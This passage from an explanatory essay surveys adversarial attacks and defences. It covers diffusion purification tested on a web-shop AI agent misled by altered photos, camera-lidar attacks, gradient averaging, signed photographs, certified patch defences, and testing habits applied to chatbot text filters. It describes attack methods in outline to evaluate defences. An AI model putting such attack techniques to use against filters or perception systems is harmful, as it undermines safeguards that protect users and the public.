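Much of the apparent protection also comes from randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which accuracy fell to 16.8% once the researchers controlled for the random noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers mostly weaken or redirect an attacker's changes and rarely restore the classifier's original response.

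**Purification for an AI agent.** Purification did somewhat better in the most recent test, reported in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The test used an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker tries to make the agent pick the wrong item by visibly altering one product photo while keeping the product recognisable. The table shows the share of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly. An unaware attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence, and an adaptive attacker knows both.

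| Defence | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker | Accuracy lost on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% | 3.0 points |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% | 5.3 points |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% | 3.0 points |
| Random noise only | 39.6% | 12.1% | 3.4 points |

In these experiments, purification clearly beats the defences that need less computation. But Lin and colleagues describe their results against adaptive attacks as upper limits, because a better attack could lower them, and DiffPure's history makes that likely. They also found that the purifier has to work at the picture's full resolution. Shrinking pictures to the size the diffusion model expects lowered accuracy by 36 points on questions about text in photographs, because small letters disappeared. An age estimator may have the same problem with fine wrinkles and skin texture.

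No one in the makeup experiment tried to design makeup that would survive the filter, so the filter's gain of 5.8 percentage points is comparable to DiffPure's first results, before researchers began attacking the purifier itself. The comparison is an analogy, because makeup is a large, visible change applied by hand, and the filter's designers trained it specifically to remove makeup.

### Extra sensors in driving

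A face gate with colour, depth, infrared and thermal cameras is harder to fool than one with a single camera. Many self-driving cars likewise combine a camera with *lidar*, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and often add radar. A sticker that confuses the camera has little effect on the lidar's distance readings, so the combination should be harder to fool. This assumes that no single object can mislead both sensors.

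Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested that assumption. They used a computer to reshape roadside objects, such as a traffic cone, so that a driving system would fail to detect them. Changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the laser reflections. The attack worked more than 90% of the time across several objects and fusion systems, and the researchers confirmed with 3D-printed versions that real sensors could pick up the effect. In simulation, a car running an industry-grade driving system hit the object every time.

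Chen, Lyu and colleagues had the same difficulty with shape when they combined radar and sound to detect masks. A second sensor helps most when it responds to something the attacker cannot change with the object used to fool the first sensor, such as the material or temperature of the surface.

The protection gained from using several sensors also depends on how the software combines them. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, hid vehicles from systems that fuse camera and lidar by placing a specially designed object on the roof. They found that the attacks succeeded mainly by corrupting the camera's part of the signal. A network that blends two signals can thus let the weaker sensor cause a wrong decision.

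A face gate can avoid this by requiring every sensor to approve, though it will then reject more honest users. A car has no equally safe option. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an object but only one to cause a sudden stop. If it brakes only when both agree, the reverse is true. The benefit of extra sensors at a face gate therefore depends partly on being able to refuse a user and ask for another check.

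### Random changes and random challenges

Random colours and prompts protect a face check because an attacker can't prepare the right response in advance. Developers of image classifiers have also tried randomness, by adding noise to each picture, resizing it by a random amount or switching off random parts of the network. They hope that a picture altered to fool the classifier under one random setting will fail under another.

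Attackers responded by designing changes that work on average. If $g_i$ is the gradient under random setting $i$, the attacker calculates it for $n$ different settings and takes the mean:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

Averaging the gradient over 20 draws tends to cancel the parts that depend on a particular setting and keep the parts that help under every setting. It reduces the random error by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. Sharif and colleagues used the same idea to compute one pattern for eyeglass frames from many photographs of the wearer.

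In the 2017 tests by Carlini and Wagner, the strongest defence switched off random parts of the network and flagged pictures on which the answers disagreed. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 that were made without knowledge of the defence. On the digits, the first attack designed to evade it failed, and the defence still caught 60%. After the researchers averaged over many random versions of the network, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Because of the randomness, the changes to CIFAR-10 pictures had to be about five times as large, but they were still too small to see.

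In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used averaging to defeat a defence that randomly resized and padded pictures. The web-shop experiment shows the same weakness in a current model. With random noise as the only defence, the agent was right on 39.6% of pages when the attacker was unaware of the noise, and on 12.1% when the attacker averaged over just two draws of it at each step.

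Random light may still work at a face gate despite these failures. Averaging works against a randomised classifier because the attacker wants the same wrong answer whatever the random setting. With random light, the correct response changes with each challenge. A red reflection is right after a red flash and wrong after a blue one, and the average of red and blue is wrong after both. The attacker therefore has to see each challenge and respond to it in time.

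A closer counterpart to a random prompt would be for a classifier to collect new evidence before deciding. A robot, for example, could move its camera to an unexpected angle, and a flat picture of an obstacle would then shift differently from a real one. This is an argument by analogy, and it applies only where the system controls the sensor, because a classifier that receives a finished file cannot collect more evidence.

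### Signed photographs

Random light protects a gate only if the pictures come from its camera. A phone with secure hardware can sign the camera's data to show its source, which makes camera injection harder. News organisations and camera makers use the same technique to show where photographs come from. Their main standard, *Content Credentials*, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

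The camera computes a *hash*, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters the picture, and signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since the camera signed it. Editing software can add its own signed entries, so a viewer can see that someone cropped the picture or used an AI tool.

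Signed capture proves only the origin of a file. Unlike a detector, it doesn't have to recognise fakes, so better image generators don't weaken it. But if someone points a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-generated picture, the resulting photograph will have a valid signature even though the scene is fake. At a face gate, this is an artefact attack, which PAD is designed to stop. A system that must resist both injection and screens therefore needs both signed capture and PAD.

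Some manufacturers have borrowed from face authentication to fill this gap. Sony's system for news photographers records depth information with the signature, so a checker can tell a real scene from a photograph of a flat screen. It probably has the same limits as depth sensing in face checks, where masks pass because they have the right shape.

The signature is also only as reliable as the camera's software. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not captured. Many genuine photographs carry no credentials, and many websites remove them, so missing credentials are weak evidence that a picture is fake.

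### A guarantee against small patches

Unlike the defences above, *certified defences* guarantee a correct answer against a precisely defined kind of attack. One kind of certified defence covers a *patch*, a small area of the picture where the attacker can change the pixels in any way. Printed stickers and eyeglass frames are physical versions of patches.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, have a classifier look at one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time and vote on what the whole picture shows. The most common vote wins. A patch that is $m$ pixels wide can touch only a limited number of bands of width $b$:

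$$k = m + b - 1$$

In the worst case, the patch switches all $k$ of those votes from the winning class to the runner-up. Each switch reduces the lead by two, so the result cannot change if the lead is greater than $2k$.

A picture 32 pixels wide has 32 bands if they wrap around the edge. With bands four pixels wide and a five-by-five-pixel patch, $k$ is 8, so the guarantee requires a lead of more than 16 votes. If 26 bands vote for "cat" and 6 for "dog", the lead is 20, and no patch of that size can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position. If the vote is 22 to 10, the lead is 12 and there is no guarantee, although a real attack might still fail. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so an adaptive attacker cannot defeat the guarantee by studying the network.

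The protection makes the classifier less accurate, because a narrow band often doesn't show enough to identify the object. With patches of this size on CIFAR-10, the defence was right on about 84% of unaltered pictures, compared with about 95% for good ordinary classifiers. It could guarantee the correct answer for only about 58%.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks parts of the picture and checks whether the classifier's answers agree. On ImageNet, it classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and could guarantee a correct answer for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. The loss in ordinary accuracy is much smaller than with earlier defences, but more than a third of pictures still have no guarantee.

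A face matcher could use the same approach against a small sticker. Eyeglass frames are harder to defend against because they stretch across most of the face and would touch nearly every vertical band. The guarantee does not apply to a print of the owner's face or a false beard, since either covers far more than a small patch.

### Testing habits that transfer

The methods researchers use to test these defences may be more useful to face gates than the defences themselves.

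**Counting the worst attack for each person.** Testers of spoof detectors already report each attack species separately. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends a stricter measure, which takes the most damaging attack for each picture before averaging. If $c(x,a)$ is 1 when the classifier is right on picture $x$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the two measures are:

$$\text{worst attack overall: } \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c(x,a) \qquad \text{worst attack for each picture: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c(x,a)$$

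Suppose lipstick gets half of a group of children past an age gate, and stubble gets the other half past. The gate scores 50% on the first measure but zero on the second, because every child has a disguise that works. The best retrained models in the age-estimation experiment scored 89% to 96% on the first measure. Their scores on the second could be lower, and the second is the better guide when a child can try several disguises.

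A login page can block someone after ten failures, and the purification tests with ten tries represent that situation. Kassis and colleagues note that a spam or phishing filter often can't do this because it can't link messages from the same sender. An age gate falls between the two. It can count attempts on one account or device, but a child can open another account or borrow a phone.

Carlini and Wagner ask developers to report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. One detector that worked well on images of digits wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures when set to catch 70% of the attacks. NIST's test of spoof detectors followed the same practice.

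*Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one that the tester builds after the developer has fully specified the defence. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to start again with knowledge of the new version. Public spoofing benchmarks instead use recordings that are older than most of the detectors they test. A face laboratory could use adaptive attacks by giving testers the product in advance, telling them how it works, and letting them improve their artefacts after each failure. This would take more time and skill than repeating a fixed set of attacks, and the results would be harder to compare between products.

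### Filters for language models

The same testing practices apply directly to the text filters that companies put in front of chatbots. A developer can report how the filter performs on the category of attack it handles worst, count refusals of harmless requests, slow down accounts that keep probing the filter, and hire people to attack it with full knowledge of how it works. Experiments on toxic comments also support the use of reweighting on text.

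The case for other defences rests on analogy. Rewording a request before the chatbot reads it resembles purification, and may remove an attacker's careful phrasing while leaving the harmful meaning intact. Recording whether text came from the user or a web page resembles signed capture, because both establish the source without showing that the content is safe.

Pulse and depth checks have no counterpart in text filters, because there is no living body to sense. A photograph of a face differs physically from a face, and a good enough sensor can measure the difference. A harmful request contains the same characters whether an attacker or a curious student types it, so the filter has to classify it by what the words mean and what someone could do with the answer. In that respect, the filter's task is closer to estimating the age of a disguised teenager than to detecting a printed photo.
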